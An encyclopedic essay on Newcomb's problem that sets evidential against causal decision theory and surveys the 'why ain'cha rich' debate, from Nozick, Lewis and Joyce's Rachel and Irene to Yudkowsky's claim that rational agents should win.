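# "Rational agents should win": Newcomb's problem as a test of rationality in early AI risk writing

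## Newcomb's problem and two ways to compute expected value

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the field that studies how a rational person should choose when the results are uncertain. A chooser faces two boxes and may take one of them or both. How much money the boxes hold depends on a prediction someone has already made about what the chooser will do. Decision theorists care about the puzzle because two principles of rational choice that both seem obvious lead to opposite choices. People who follow one principle predictably end up with far less money than people who follow the other, and philosophers have argued since the 1970s over whether this counts against the principle. In January 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of artificial intelligence, answered that it does. He held that rational agents should win, and that a theory whose followers reliably lose has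 something wrong with it.

### The two boxes

William Newcomb, a physicist in California, thought up the puzzle. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it at a cocktail party from a mutual friend at Princeton, according to Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002). Nozick wrote about it in his dissertation and then published it in 1969 in the article "Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice".

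In Nozick's version, a being has an excellent record of predicting people's choices, including those of other people in this situation. It presents you with two boxes. The first holds $1,000, and the second holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the second box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). If the being predicted that you would take only the second box, it put the million inside. If it predicted that you would take both, or that you would let a random event such as a coin toss decide, it left the second box empty. You know all these rules. The being made its prediction and either filled the second box or left it empty before you chose.

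Later writers changed two details, as Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, point out. Nozick made both boxes opaque, while the usual version now lets the chooser see the $1,000. He also gave no figure for the being's accuracy and spoke only of the chooser's "enormous confidence" in it. Schmidtz and Wright put the accuracy at 90%. The calculations below use the 99% of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, and the payoffs are the same in every version:

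| | Predictor expected one-boxing | Predictor expected two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take only the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes comes from comparing the payoffs within each column. If the million is there (left column), two-boxing pays $1,001,000 and one-boxing pays $1,000,000. If it is not (right column), two-boxing pays $1,000 and one-boxing pays nothing. Two-boxing is better by $1,000 in both cases. One option dominates another when it gives a better result in every possible state of the world, and the principle of dominance is the rule that one should take a dominating option when there is one. Nozick later imagined that the second box had a transparent back and that someone had been staring into it for a week. Whatever she sees, she knows you will leave with $1,000 more if you take both boxes.

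The case for taking one box starts from the predictor's record of correctly predicting people's choices. Given that record, you will almost certainly get $1,000 if you take both boxes and $1 million if you take only the opaque one.

Most people who meet the puzzle find one of these arguments plainly right, but they disagree about which one. In his 1974 *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*, Martin Gardner printed Nozick's comments on the letters readers sent after an earlier column. Of the first 148 letters, 89 favored taking one box and 37 favored taking both. Thirteen writers thought the conditions impossible or inconsistent, four thought that no such predictor could exist, and five recommended cheating. Professionals still disagree too. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, counts fifty-seven years of debate without a consensus.

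### Weighting outcomes by what the act indicates

The one-boxer's argument relies on expected utility, the standard measure of how good an option is. An outcome's utility is a number that represents how much the chooser wants it. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. To keep the arithmetic simple, writers on Newcomb's problem usually count one dollar as one unit of utility, so a 30% chance of $100 has an expected utility of 30.

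The probabilities used to calculate an act's expected value have to depend somehow on the act. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, so he should not study. This is dominance reasoning, and it is a mistake here because studying makes passing more likely.

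Probability theory has a ready way to do this, the conditional probability. P(S | A), the probability of a state S given an act A, is the probability that S and A are both true, divided by the probability of A. If u(A, S) is the utility of doing A when S is the state of the world, the evidential formula is

V(A) = Σ P(S | A) × u(A, S)

where the sum runs over all the possible states. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that one should choose the act with the highest V. The formula comes from the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, and V measures how good the news would be that one had done A. Applied to Newcomb's problem with a 99% accurate predictor, it gives:

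- One-boxing: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two-boxing: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So a follower of EDT takes one box, and by this measure the decision is not close.

EDT recommends one-boxing even when the predictor is much less accurate than this. Let R be the probability that the prediction is correct, whichever choice the person makes. One-boxing is then worth R × 1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth (1 − R) × 1,001,000 + R × 1,000, or 1,001,000 − 1,000,000 × R. One-boxing is worth more when 2,000,000 × R is greater than 1,001,000, so EDT recommends it whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%, hardly better than a coin toss. The threshold is so low because the million is a thousand times the sure payment. Neal notes that with a ratio of ten to one it would be 55%.

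Nozick presumed that everybody would take both boxes if the predictor were 60% accurate. Neal thinks he was wrong and that many people would still take one. EDT recommends taking one box at that accuracy, because its expected value is $600,000, compared with $401,000 for taking both.

For the calculation to work, "99% accurate" must mean that the predictor is right about 99% of one-boxers and 99% of two-boxers. Being right about 99% of people overall is not enough. Suppose that 99 people in 100 take both boxes and that the predictor, with no skill, predicts two-boxing every time. It is right 99% of the time, yet no one-boxer ever finds a million, and a follower of EDT who knew this would take both boxes. Neal therefore makes equal accuracy for both groups a condition of the problem. He also requires that the chooser know nothing about herself that makes the general record a poor guide to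 her own case. For example, a philosophy student who knows that the predictor looks only at people's occupations, and that philosophy students nearly always two-box, can work out that her opaque box is empty before she decides.

### Weighting outcomes by what the act can change

In his original article, Nozick considered and rejected a compromise that would apply dominance where the states are probabilistically independent of the acts and the evidential formula elsewhere. His counterexample was a man who knows that his father is either S, who died in his thirties of a painful inherited disease, or T, who did not. A child of S inherits the disease, and with it a tendency toward the scholarly life. The man must choose between graduate school and professional baseball, and he somewhat prefers graduate school. But he reasons that choosing it would be a sign that S is his father, and therefore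 that he will die young, so he becomes a baseball player.

In Gardner's column Nozick called this reasoning "perfectly wild". The son's career is evidence about who his father is, so the conditional probabilities differ between the two acts, but nothing he does can change his parentage. Nozick concluded that dominance depends on whether the act influences the state. (Most of the later literature makes the same point with a smoker and a hidden lesion.) He therefore favored taking both boxes, though he granted that Newcomb's problem is less clear than the case of the two fathers.

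Robert Stalnaker (1980), in *Letter to David Lewis*, a two-page letter written in May 1972, turned the thought into a formula. In place of the probability of S given A, he proposed the probability of a conditional: if I were to do A, then S would be the case. That someone acts in a certain way can make a welcome state more probable in our eyes without contributing to it, and "only an ostrich", he wrote, would treat this as a reason to act. In Newcomb's problem the choice has no effect on the prediction. The probability that the box would be full if I took one box is therefore the same as the probability that it would be full if I took both, and each is simply the probability that it is full. The formula then takes the short form that Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem, edited by Arif Ahmed*, gives for causal decision theory (CDT):

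U(A) = Σ P(S) × u(A, S)

This short form works only if the chooser describes states that the act cannot influence. The student can use the state "I would pass if I studied and fail if I did not", since studying does not change whether that is true of him. "I pass the exam" is unsuitable because it depends on whether he studies. With suitable states, studying also has the higher expected value under the causal formula. Versions of CDT differ in how they handle this requirement, but all of them favor taking both boxes here.

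Let p be the chooser's credence, or degree of belief, that the opaque box is full. One-boxing has the causal expected utility p × 1,000,000. Two-boxing has p × 1,001,000 + (1 − p) × 1,000, which comes to p × 1,000,000 + 1,000. The difference is $1,000 whatever p is:

| Credence that the box is full | One-boxing | Two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |
| 99% | $990,000 | $991,000 |

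The predictor's accuracy does not appear in this calculation, so there is no threshold of accuracy at which the choice changes. A follower of CDT takes both boxes even if the predictor has never made a mistake.

A person who is sure that she will take both boxes, and who trusts the predictor, should be 99% confident that the opaque box is empty. She then expects $11,000, which is also what the evidential formula gives for two-boxing. Stalnaker, who regards taking both boxes as rational, remarks that after doing so it is also rational to bet that the million is not there. If he had taken one box, it would have been rational to bet that it was. He sees no reason for regret, since the other choice would have changed the fair odds but not the contents of the box.

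The two formulas measure different averages over a population of choosers, as Sjölander (2026) explains in statistical terms in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*. One is the average utility among the people who in fact perform an act, and the other is the average that would result if an outside intervention made everyone perform it. Among people who in fact take one box, the average is $990,000. If someone stepped in after the boxes were full or empty and made everyone take one box, the number of full boxes would not change, and everyone who had meant to take both would lose $1,000. James Joyce, in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), calls acts that score well on the first measure auspicious, because they are signs of good results, and acts that score well on the second efficacious, because they help bring good results about. In ordinary life the same acts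 are usually both, so it took an odd problem like Newcomb's to separate the two theories.

According to Gallow, the view that EDT favors one-boxing is standard but by no means universal. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, for instance, argues that in realistic cases a chooser can learn all she can about the prediction before she acts. Her act then gives her no further evidence about it, so both formulas recommend taking the $1,000. The dispute about riches concerns the problem as most writers understand it, in which the formulas conflict.

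### The riches argument

In 1981 the Princeton philosopher David Lewis, in *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, recorded a taunt that one-boxers aimed at two-boxers like himself: "if you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Ahmed and Price (2011), in *Arntzenius on “Why ain'cha rich?”*, call it the best-known argument for EDT. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, sets out their version step by step and locates the trouble in the last inference. With that inference written out as a premise of its own, the argument runs:

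1. On average, people who one-box in Newcomb's problem come away with more money than people who two-box.
2. Anyone who faces the problem can see this in advance.
3. So two-boxers end up poorer than one-boxers, and predictably so. (From 1 and 2.)
4. If people who choose one way predictably end up poorer than people who choose another way, their choice is irrational. (Disputed.)
5. So two-boxing is irrational, and CDT, which recommends it, is mistaken. (From 3 and 4.)

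Causal decision theorists grant the first three steps but dispute premise 4. As Nozick told Gardner's readers, the defender of dominance "does believe he will end up with only $1,000" and still thinks it best to take both boxes. Lewis's reply, that the riches were reserved for the irrational, is a way of denying that premise. He also uses a different comparison. The premise compares two-boxers with one-boxers, who mostly found a full box. Lewis compares what the two-boxer gets with what he would have got by taking only one of the same boxes, which is $1,000 less.

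Premise 4 is about one choice in one problem. Its general form, which may be called the winning criterion, is that a theory of rational choice should be judged by how well the agents who follow it do. Applying the criterion requires a definition of "how well", and Sjölander complains that authors frequently claim that one decision theory outperforms another without giving one.

For some thirty years, mostly philosophers debated the problem, and they had a human chooser in mind. In the 2000s it also drew in people who wanted to specify how a powerful AI should decide. The most prominent was Yudkowsky, who worked on the question at the Singularity Institute in San Francisco, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For this purpose, EDT and CDT are candidate designs. Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, stresses that the two camps have turned their positions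 into different algorithms for choosing between actions, and a programmer has to give the machine some algorithm. The riches argument had an obvious appeal in these circles. *Newcomb's Problem*, an explanatory page on Arbital from the same community, reduces the case for one-boxing to the observation that one-boxers tend to walk away rich, two-boxers tend to walk away poor, and rich is better. A machine might also be able to change its own decision rule before the predictor arrives, which a human could not easily do. Yudkowsky argued that on a large class of problems, an agent with that ability would end up using neither EDT nor CDT, even if it began with one of them.

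## Lewis's predictor who changes sides

Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who published an early version of causal decision theory in 1978, answered the riches argument before Lewis did. They concluded that if someone predicts behavior very well and "rewards predicted irrationality richly, then irrationality will be richly rewarded". In their view, one-boxers get their millions because the predictor chose to reward one-boxing, and the money is no evidence that they chose well. They added that people who leave the $1,000 behind would still end up richest in a variant where everyone can see what the boxes hold.

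### What the two-boxer never had

Lewis agrees with them. He traces the dispute to two kinds of "if" sentence, both true in Newcomb's problem. The one-boxer relies on indicative conditionals: if I take one box I will be a millionaire, and if I take both I will not. The two-boxer relies on counterfactual conditionals: if I took only one box, I would be $1,000 poorer than I will be after taking both.

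One-boxers think that Lewis irrationally chose not to have his million. He replies that nobody ever gave him that choice. When the two-boxers chose, "there were no millions to be had", and they could only take $1,000 or leave it. (Joyce later gave much the same answer to a character called Rachel.)

Lewis also corrects Gibbard and Harper's wording. A reward normally comes after an act and because of it, but here the predictor places the money beforehand, based on a prediction. Lewis therefore says that the predictor "pre-rewards" irrationality, so that nobody will think the irrational act caused the money to be there.

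Gallow's *Riches and Rationality*, a dialogue between a one-boxer, Erica, and a two-boxer, Chloe, describes a variant that makes the order of events clear. The day before the choice, the predictor either deposits the million in the chooser's bank account or deposits nothing, and the chooser may not check the balance. She then decides whether to take a box containing $1,000. Erica and Chloe agree that this is the same problem in all relevant respects. Erica would still leave the box, and Chloe points out that leaving it adds nothing to the account.

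This point is easily confused with another complaint about one-boxers, that they are "managing the news" by acting to get good news about the box when the act does nothing to fill it. Plommer (2017), in a reader's comment on Arbital's account of Lewis, separates the two. One-boxers do end up richer, because the predictor has paid them for being the kind of people who take one box. The complaint about managing the news is a reason to think their choice is irrational anyway. A one-boxer who unforeseeably switched to both boxes at the last moment would still get the million, plus another $1,000.

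### Can a predictor pay for whatever EDT rejects?

Lewis concludes, with regret, that one-boxers do not have to accept Gibbard and Harper's moral, that a good enough predictor with enough money could arrange for irrational people to end up rich. The moral sounds like something both sides could accept, because it seems to hold whatever rationality is. If one-boxers had to accept it, they would have to give up the riches argument, because its disputed premise, that a choice which predictably leaves people poorer is irrational, would be false by anyone's standard of rationality.

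Lewis imagines that the predictor changes sides. The predictor used to leave a million for people he expected to take one box, the choice that CDT rejects. Now he announces that he will leave a million exactly when he predicts the choice that EDT rejects, whichever that is. If EDT rejects neither choice, he will never leave a million. He predicts as well as before, the chooser trusts his predictions, and anyone who takes both boxes still gets the sure $1,000. If this new problem is possible, followers of EDT will predictably be poor, and they will need the same excuse as Lewis.

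Which choice does EDT reject in the new problem? Let x be the chooser's probability that the million is there given that she takes one box, and y her probability that it is there given that she takes both. The evidential formula gives:

- One-boxing: 1,000,000 × x
- Two-boxing: 1,000,000 × y + 1,000

One-boxing has the higher value when x is greater than y + .001, where .001 is the sure $1,000 as a fraction of the million. It is therefore worth giving up the $1,000 only if taking one box is strong enough evidence for the million to raise its probability by more than a tenth of a percentage point.

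Suppose first that x is less than y + .001. EDT then rejects one-boxing, so the predictor leaves a million for anyone he expects to take one box. The chooser knows this and trusts his predictions, so she thinks the million is almost certainly there if she takes one box and almost certainly missing if she takes both. But that makes x close to 1 and y close to 0, so x is much greater than y + .001, which contradicts the supposition. The chooser again faces the original problem, where EDT recommends one-boxing.

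If x is instead greater than y + .001, EDT rejects two-boxing, so the predictor leaves a million for the people he expects to take both boxes. That makes x close to 0 and y close to 1, which again contradicts the assumption. If the predictor were 99% accurate, one-boxing would be worth $10,000 and two-boxing $991,000.

The only other possibility is a tie, where x exactly equals y + .001. EDT then rejects neither choice, and the predictor leaves no million for anybody. A chooser who believes his announcement is certain she won't get the million whatever she chooses, so x and y are both zero. Two-boxing is then better by $1,000, which contradicts the assumption of a tie.

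The new problem is impossible because one of the three cases would have to hold, and all of them are impossible. When the predictor convincingly announces that he will pay for a choice, he makes that choice good news, and EDT recommends whichever choice is the best news. In the original problem, by contrast, he can promise to pay for one-boxing and CDT will still reject it, because by CDT's standard two-boxing is better by $1,000 whatever he announces.

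Lewis limits this result in two ways. First, the chooser must expect the pre-reward. If a predictor secretly left millions for two-boxers while everyone believed that he was paying one-boxers, people who chose irrationally by EDT's standard would get rich, but only by surprise. Lewis cannot explain his own poverty as a surprise, because two-boxers "knew what to expect".

The other limit is that the pre-reward must be large enough to outweigh everything else. If the opaque box held at most $500, EDT would recommend taking both boxes however good the predictor was. The predictor could then consistently reward one-boxing, the choice that EDT rejects. But one-boxers would leave with $500 and two-boxers with $1,000, so nobody could use the "Why ain'cha rich?" argument against two-boxers.

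### A chooser who already knows what she will do

Lewis had presented the argument in a talk in 1978, and he reports an objection from the discussion. A follower of EDT who faces the predictor's new policy might reason that she will do whatever EDT recommends, so there is almost certainly no million for her. EDT then recommends taking both boxes for the $1,000, and she does. On this account the new problem is possible after all. EDT recommends against one-boxing, the predictor pays for it, and even a one-boxer must admit that irrationality can be richly and predictably pre-rewarded.

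The objection targets the first case of the proof. This chooser is certain that she will not take one box, so the probability of that act is zero. Calculating x requires dividing by that probability, so x is undefined and there is no contradiction.

Lewis rejects the objection, although it would have helped his own side. He argues that someone who is still deliberating is not yet sure what she will do. If she is sure, she has no decision left to make, and the distinction between what EDT recommends and what it rejects no longer applies to her. If she is not sure, she must be uncertain about her beliefs, her desires, or the standard of rationality she will follow. Lewis thinks the standard is the most plausible of these in this case. But if she is uncertain which standard she will follow, she cannot begin her reasoning from the certainty that she will do what EDT recommends.

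This answer seems right, but it needs a condition that Lewis does not state. Once the chooser gives one-boxing even a small probability, x has a value again. That value is close to 1 only if the predictor is reliable about one-boxers in particular, which Neal's condition of equal accuracy ensures.

### The standoff

Lewis calls the outcome a standoff. He has not refuted the one-boxers and does not claim to. Two-boxers can consistently go on thinking that the one-boxers' riches prove nothing, while one-boxers can go on thinking that they prove a good deal, because on their theory a choice that people expect to be richly pre-rewarded is rational for that reason. The disputed premise of the riches argument follows from EDT, at least for pre-rewards that people expect, but someone who doubts EDT has no reason to accept it. The argument is therefore not a neutral test between the two theories.

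The moral that Lewis took from Gibbard and Harper has the same weakness. It explains why two-boxers are poor, but only to people who already think that one-boxing is irrational. Yudkowsky and Soares grant that an otherwise flawed theory may do well in isolated cases because the problem rewards irrationality. But they write that this explanation would be "question-begging" as a stand-alone argument against a new theory. Yudkowsky had gone further in 2008 and denied that the predictor rewards irrationality at all, arguing that it pays for a choice however people arrive at it.

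Later philosophers have reached Lewis's conclusion through other arguments. In 1985 Terence Horgan, an opponent of CDT, called the situation a stalemate. In 2018 Adam Bales defended the same view with an argument about when one person's success can count against another's rationality.

Bales imagines a group of people with black or blonde hair, who can each press a button labelled "black" or one labelled "blonde". Black-haired people who press "black" get $1,000,000, blonde people who press "blonde" get $100, and anyone who presses the wrong button gets nothing. If the two groups are equally large and 99% of each press the right button, people who press "black" get $990,000 on average and people who press "blonde" get $99. It would be absurd to conclude that the blonde people should have pressed "black".

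The comparison misleads because the two groups were in different circumstances. Bales therefore proposes that comparing people's winnings can show whether they chose rationally only if their circumstances were the same apart from their decisions and whatever those decisions make a difference to. A comparison between people with different hair colors fails this condition, because pressing a button neither changes their hair color nor tells them anything new about it.

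In Newcomb's problem, however, whether the comparison is fair depends on what "make a difference" means. If it means causing something, the comparison is unfair, because most one-boxers had a full opaque box and most two-boxers an empty one, and their choices made no difference to the contents. If it means providing evidence, their choices did make a difference, and the comparison is fair. CDT and EDT disagree about which meaning is relevant, so the riches argument succeeds only for someone who has already rejected the causal reading, and with it CDT.

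Bales also considers a 2016 attempt by Caspar Hare and Brian Hedden to get past the deadlock. In their example, a perfect predictor fills three crates, A, B and C, according to which one he expects you to take. Taking B is at least as good as taking A whatever he predicted, and better if he predicted A. Once you rule out A, the same reasoning favors C over B. Hare and Hedden argue that a rational follower of CDT will therefore take C. People who take C find all three crates empty, while people who take A get $1,000,000.

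The causal comparison favors two-boxing in Newcomb's problem, but in this example it favors none of the options, because every choice pays the same when all three crates are empty. Hare and Hedden conclude that there is no stalemate here. Bales replies that a tie is enough to block the argument. Anyone who calls taking C irrational still has to compare people who had full crates with people who had empty ones, a comparison that causal decision theorists do not accept. The reply works, although this causal decision theorist is in a weaker position than Lewis, who could at least point to an extra $1,000.

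### A game in which EDT loses

Chloe, the two-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, wants to keep some connection between rationality and money. She ends up arguing that the wealth people create by their choices is what matters, not the wealth they find waiting for them. With a 90% accurate predictor, a two-boxer finds $101,000 in the boxes on average and takes all of it, while a one-boxer finds $901,000 on average and leaves $1,000 behind. Erica still thinks she should get credit for the millions, because leaving the $1,000 is evidence that they are there.

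Chloe's proposal is also a version of causal decision theory that Gallow has defended, and Weatherson uses it to make trouble for the one-boxers' side of the standoff. In his game the chooser sees how a fair coin has landed and announces "Up" or "Down". A demon, who has not seen the coin, hears the announcement and guesses heads or tails. The demon is an excellent predictor and has already predicted what the chooser would announce after heads and what she would announce after tails. The chooser's payoffs, in units of utility, are:

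| Coin and announcement | Demon guesses heads | Demon guesses tails |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should announce "Up", but the theories differ about what to announce after tails. If the demon expects "Up" after tails as well, the announcement gives him no information and he guesses at random, so the chooser gets 34 on average. If he expects "Down" after tails and hears it, he correctly guesses tails and the chooser gets 44. EDT therefore recommends "Down". But someone who follows this plan reveals how the coin landed every time. She gets 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42.

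Gallow's theory compares the margins by which each announcement beats the other. If the demon expected "Up", announcing "Up" beats announcing "Down" by 34 to 22, because a surprised demon also guesses at random. If he expected "Down", announcing "Down" wins by only 44 to 40. The margin for "Up" is larger, so the theory recommends "Up" after tails too. The demon then always guesses at random, and the chooser gets the average of 40, 400, 40 and 28, which is 127.

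This time, followers of EDT predictably end up poorer. Weatherson concludes that EDT's defenders cannot coherently use the riches argument, since it would sometimes count against them, but he does not conclude that EDT is false. He also shows that the ranking depends on a payoff outside the disputed choice. The theories disagree only about what to do after tails, and the 400 is available only after heads, yet EDT would come out ahead if the 400 were any positive number below 60. *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses* (2021) goes further and presents a schema for constructing a problem case against any decision theory.

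Weatherson's game doesn't refute Lewis's proof, because the proof concerns a single choice and what the chooser expects when she makes it. After tails, a follower of EDT expects to do best by announcing "Down", and she gets the 44 she expects. Her plan costs her money only when the coin lands heads. A defender of EDT could therefore say that she never makes a choice that is foreseeably worse on the evidence she has at the time. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, gives this kind of answer to similar cases.

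In a blog post that shares Lewis's title, *Why ain'cha rich?*, Wolfgang Schwarz (2021) objects that this answer judges a theory by its expected payoff at the moment of decision, calculated with conditional probabilities. That is EDT's own formula, so the riches argument for EDT "has EDT as a premise". Schwarz prefers to compare people whose opaque boxes have the same contents, and by that comparison two-boxers always do better. He admits that he cannot justify this preference without begging the question either.

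Weatherson says the riches argument is about which theory a person would have been best off adopting originally, whereas EDT and the causal theories tell her what to do in the situation she is now in. His game is no objection to people who use riches arguments for theories that do not work this way. He thinks there are other arguments against those theories, especially from cases where everyone knows that a generally reliable predictor has made a mistake.

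## Joyce's Rachel and Irene

Lewis explained why two-boxers are poor, but a one-boxer can still ask them whether they wish they were one-boxers. Joyce, who defends CDT, took up this question in his 1999 book through an exchange between Rachel and Irene, who have both met a generous psychologist.

### A bill on Monday, a deposit on Friday

A brilliant and very rich psychologist knows you well enough to predict your choices with high accuracy. One Monday he stops you on your way to the bank, holds out a thousand-dollar bill and says you may take it. He explains that he predicted your choice the previous Friday. If he expected you to refuse the bill, he deposited $1,000,000 in your bank account that day, and if he expected you to take it, he deposited nothing. Refusing the bill corresponds to one-boxing, and taking it to two-boxing.

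Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, considers Joyce's version equivalent to Nozick's and thinks it shows very well that refusing the money causes nothing. Joyce adapted it from a 1985 version by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, who pointed out that the boxes can confuse people in ways that make one-boxing more appealing.

The boxes are a likely source of confusion. In the version with boxes, a one-boxer can explain that she would rather have a million than a thousand, and she does walk away carrying the million. She cannot give this explanation in Joyce's version, where the psychologist stops her on the way to the bank and holds out only a thousand-dollar bill. If the million exists, she already owns it, and she will keep it whether or not she takes the bill.

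Erica, the one-boxer in Gallow's dialogue, suggests measuring what a choice earns by how much the chooser's fortune grows when she makes it. This measure also gives different results in the two versions. In the version with boxes, Erica's fortune grew by $1,000,000 and Chloe's by $1,000. In the bank-account variant, Erica's fortune would not have grown at all, and Chloe's would still have grown by $1,000. Since Erica treats the two games as the same problem, she cannot rely on a measure that ranks the players differently in each.

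The four possible totals are the same as before, and the prediction still comes before the choice, so EDT still favors refusing the bill and CDT still favors taking it. A consistent one-boxer refuses, even if this now feels stranger. That feeling does not settle the dispute, since she can reply that the bank version makes it too easy to forget why some accounts are full.

### Rachel's answer

Rachel takes the bill and has $1,000, while Irene refuses it and has $1,000,000. When Irene asks why she isn't rich, Rachel replies that she is "not the kind of person the psychologist thinks will refuse the money". She knew that she was the type who takes it and that the psychologist knew this too, so it was reasonable for her to think that her account was empty and that $1,000 was the most she could get.

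So far this is close to Lewis's answer. Irene then asks whether Rachel wishes she were the refusing type. Joyce thinks Rachel "can and should admit" the wish, since it would have been better for her to be that type. One might expect a committed causal decision theorist to deny it, but that would be hard to believe from someone who has just missed a million dollars.

Irene takes Rachel's wish as an admission that taking the money wasn't so smart after all. Rachel answers that she can have this wish and still think people should take the $1,000, whatever type they are. In Joyce's words, she is "wishing for Irene's options, not sanctioning her choice".

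Joyce adds that the wish might give Rachel a reason to try to change her type before the psychologist makes his deposit, if she thinks this could affect his prediction. Once she believes that she can no longer influence what he does, the wish gives her no reason to refuse the bill. Joyce's passage appears in *Decision theory and "winning"*, a draft section for a guide to decision theory on the discussion site LessWrong.

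### The act and the kind of person

In her reply, Rachel separates the question of which act is better from the question of which kind of person it is better to be. She thinks that once the psychologist has either made the deposit or not, taking the bill is the better act. But she also thinks it is better to be the kind of person who refuses such bills, at least where there are psychologists like this one.

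She can use CDT for both judgments. Suppose that on Thursday someone offers her a treatment that would reliably turn her into a refuser, and that the psychologist will be 99% accurate about her either way. The treatment would affect the deposit. She can expect $990,000 if she is a refuser on Monday and $11,000 if she is a taker, so she should pay up to $979,000 for the treatment. If nobody offers it until Monday, she should decline it even if it is free, because its only effect would be to make her refuse $1,000.

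Like other causal decision theorists, Rachel denies the fourth premise of the riches argument, that a choice which predictably leaves people poorer is irrational. She does grant that she would have been better off as a refuser. But Irene still needs a further principle to reach her conclusion, roughly that it is rational to act like the kind of person one would wish to be. The philosopher David Gauthier defended a view of this sort in the 1980s, and Joyce rejects it.

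Ahmed and Price, whom the LessWrong draft quotes, are unconvinced by answers like Rachel's. They argue that if everyone knows a "strategy" will do better on average, it is rational to play it, and it is no use complaining that the problem rewards irrationality. But "strategy" could mean either the refusal on Monday or the settled tendency to refuse that the psychologist detected on Friday. Rachel agrees that the tendency does better but denies that the refusal does, so repeating that refusers are richer on average does not answer her.

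In *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions*, the philosopher Richard Chappell adapts a case from Derek Parfit in which acting on a tendency that is good to have looks plainly foolish. Tom always carries out his threats, and everyone can see this. He straps on a bomb and threatens to blow up himself and his neighbor Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes. Joe obeys, and later takes a pill that makes him visibly disposed to ignore threats, whatever the consequences. Tom leaves him alone until a mental glitch leads Tom to threaten him again. Joe ignores the threat, and both men die.

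Taking the pill was sensible, but Chappell thinks ignoring the final threat was disastrous. If he is right, a disposition can be worth having even though acting on it is sometimes irrational, and Irene's principle fails as a general rule. The case is weaker as an argument about Newcomb's problem, because when Joe acts, he already knows his disposition has failed to deter Tom. Irene has no sign that the psychologist misjudged her, and as far as she can tell, her refusal is evidence that the million is in her account.

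Greene gives the opposing side a better argument. He compares decision theory to experimental science, where a researcher varies one thing and observes what it changes. If the researcher varies only the act and leaves the deposits as they are, taking the bill makes people $1,000 richer. But the researcher could instead vary the decision theory that people follow, before the psychologist makes his predictions, and would then find that theories that recommend refusing the bill tend to bring people $1 million. Both experiments measure causes and effects, so Greene thinks a person can share the causal decision theorist's interest in causes and still favor one-boxing.

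This is a difficulty for Rachel, because her concern with causes does not explain why she should be judged by the first experiment. She must also claim that a theory of rational choice is about acts. That claim is plausible, since on Monday she has only an act left to choose, but Irene can reasonably ask her to defend it.

Joyce maintained that acts are what matter. Rachel regrets her type but is content with her act. Joyce (2012), in *Regret and instability in causal decision theory*, went further and argued that a person can rationally choose an act she knows she will later regret. Rationality requires only that she maximize causal expected utility, using beliefs that reflect all her evidence about what her acts are likely to cause.

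### What exactly does Rachel envy?

Yudkowsky quoted the exchange in *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* (2008) and objected that Rachel envies Irene only for her choice, which he thought a rational person never does. The objection has some force. The psychologist gave Irene a million because he expected her to refuse the bill, and he would have given Rachel a million too if he had expected the same of her. Irene had no other advantage, such as being cleverer or better liked by him.

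Chappell replies that Rachel doesn't envy the choice at all. What she would like is to have the refuser's disposition when the psychologist makes his prediction, and then to surprise him by taking the bill. Putting each woman's account together with each woman's act shows what he means:

| | Refuse the bill, like Irene | Take the bill, like Rachel |
|---|---|---|
| Irene's account | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
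| Rachel's account | $0 | $1,000 |

Rachel wants Irene's account because she would gain a million dollars if she could exchange accounts and keep her own act. Exchanging acts and keeping her own account would lose her $1,000.

A one-boxer may object that the top right cell, where Rachel gets $1,001,000, is unrealistic. If the psychologist is very reliable, almost nobody who takes the bill has a full account, and if he is perfect, nobody does. In *Why one-box?*, a discussion on LessWrong, one reader argues that a person's type causes her decisions, so she cannot decide against her type. But Rachel can believe that $1,001,000 is impossible for someone like her, be certain that her account is empty, and still take the bill because $1,000 is better than nothing. She can also accept that her decision has causes, since she only compares what would follow from taking the bill with what would follow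 from refusing it.

It is harder to say whether Rachel can explain Irene's better bank account without mentioning Irene's choice. Wells tries to give such an explanation in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. He starts with a game much like Bales's hair color example, in which an observer fills the opaque box for people with blue eyes. He then supposes that the predictor in Newcomb's problem uses a brain scan and fills the box for people with a certain neural property, E, which one-boxers tend to have and two-boxers tend to lack. On this view, one-boxers are rich because they have E, just as people in the first game are rich because they have blue eyes.

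This describes the advantage without mentioning a choice, but people know their eye color and do not know whether they have E. Choosing one box tells them nothing new about their eye color, whereas it is evidence that they have E. As Wells notes, EDT therefore also recommends taking both boxes in the eye-color game. Wells's comparison is persuasive only if this difference is irrelevant, and a follower of EDT thinks it determines which choice is rational.

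Rachel's talk of "types" has a similar weakness. If her type is a settled trait, which she would still have if she surprised herself by refusing the bill, she can describe Irene's advantage as a trait. But if Rachel knows her own trait and that the psychologist relied on it, refusing would give her no reason to think her account was full. EDT would then also recommend taking the bill, and the two theories would no longer differ on her case.

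Suppose instead that being the refusing type just means being someone who will in fact refuse. Yudkowsky later used "decision-type" in roughly this way, to mean the sort of decision a person makes, "being the person that she is". Refusing would then show Rachel that she had been the refusing type all along, and the two theories disagree again. But now Rachel cannot describe Irene's type without mentioning Irene's choice.

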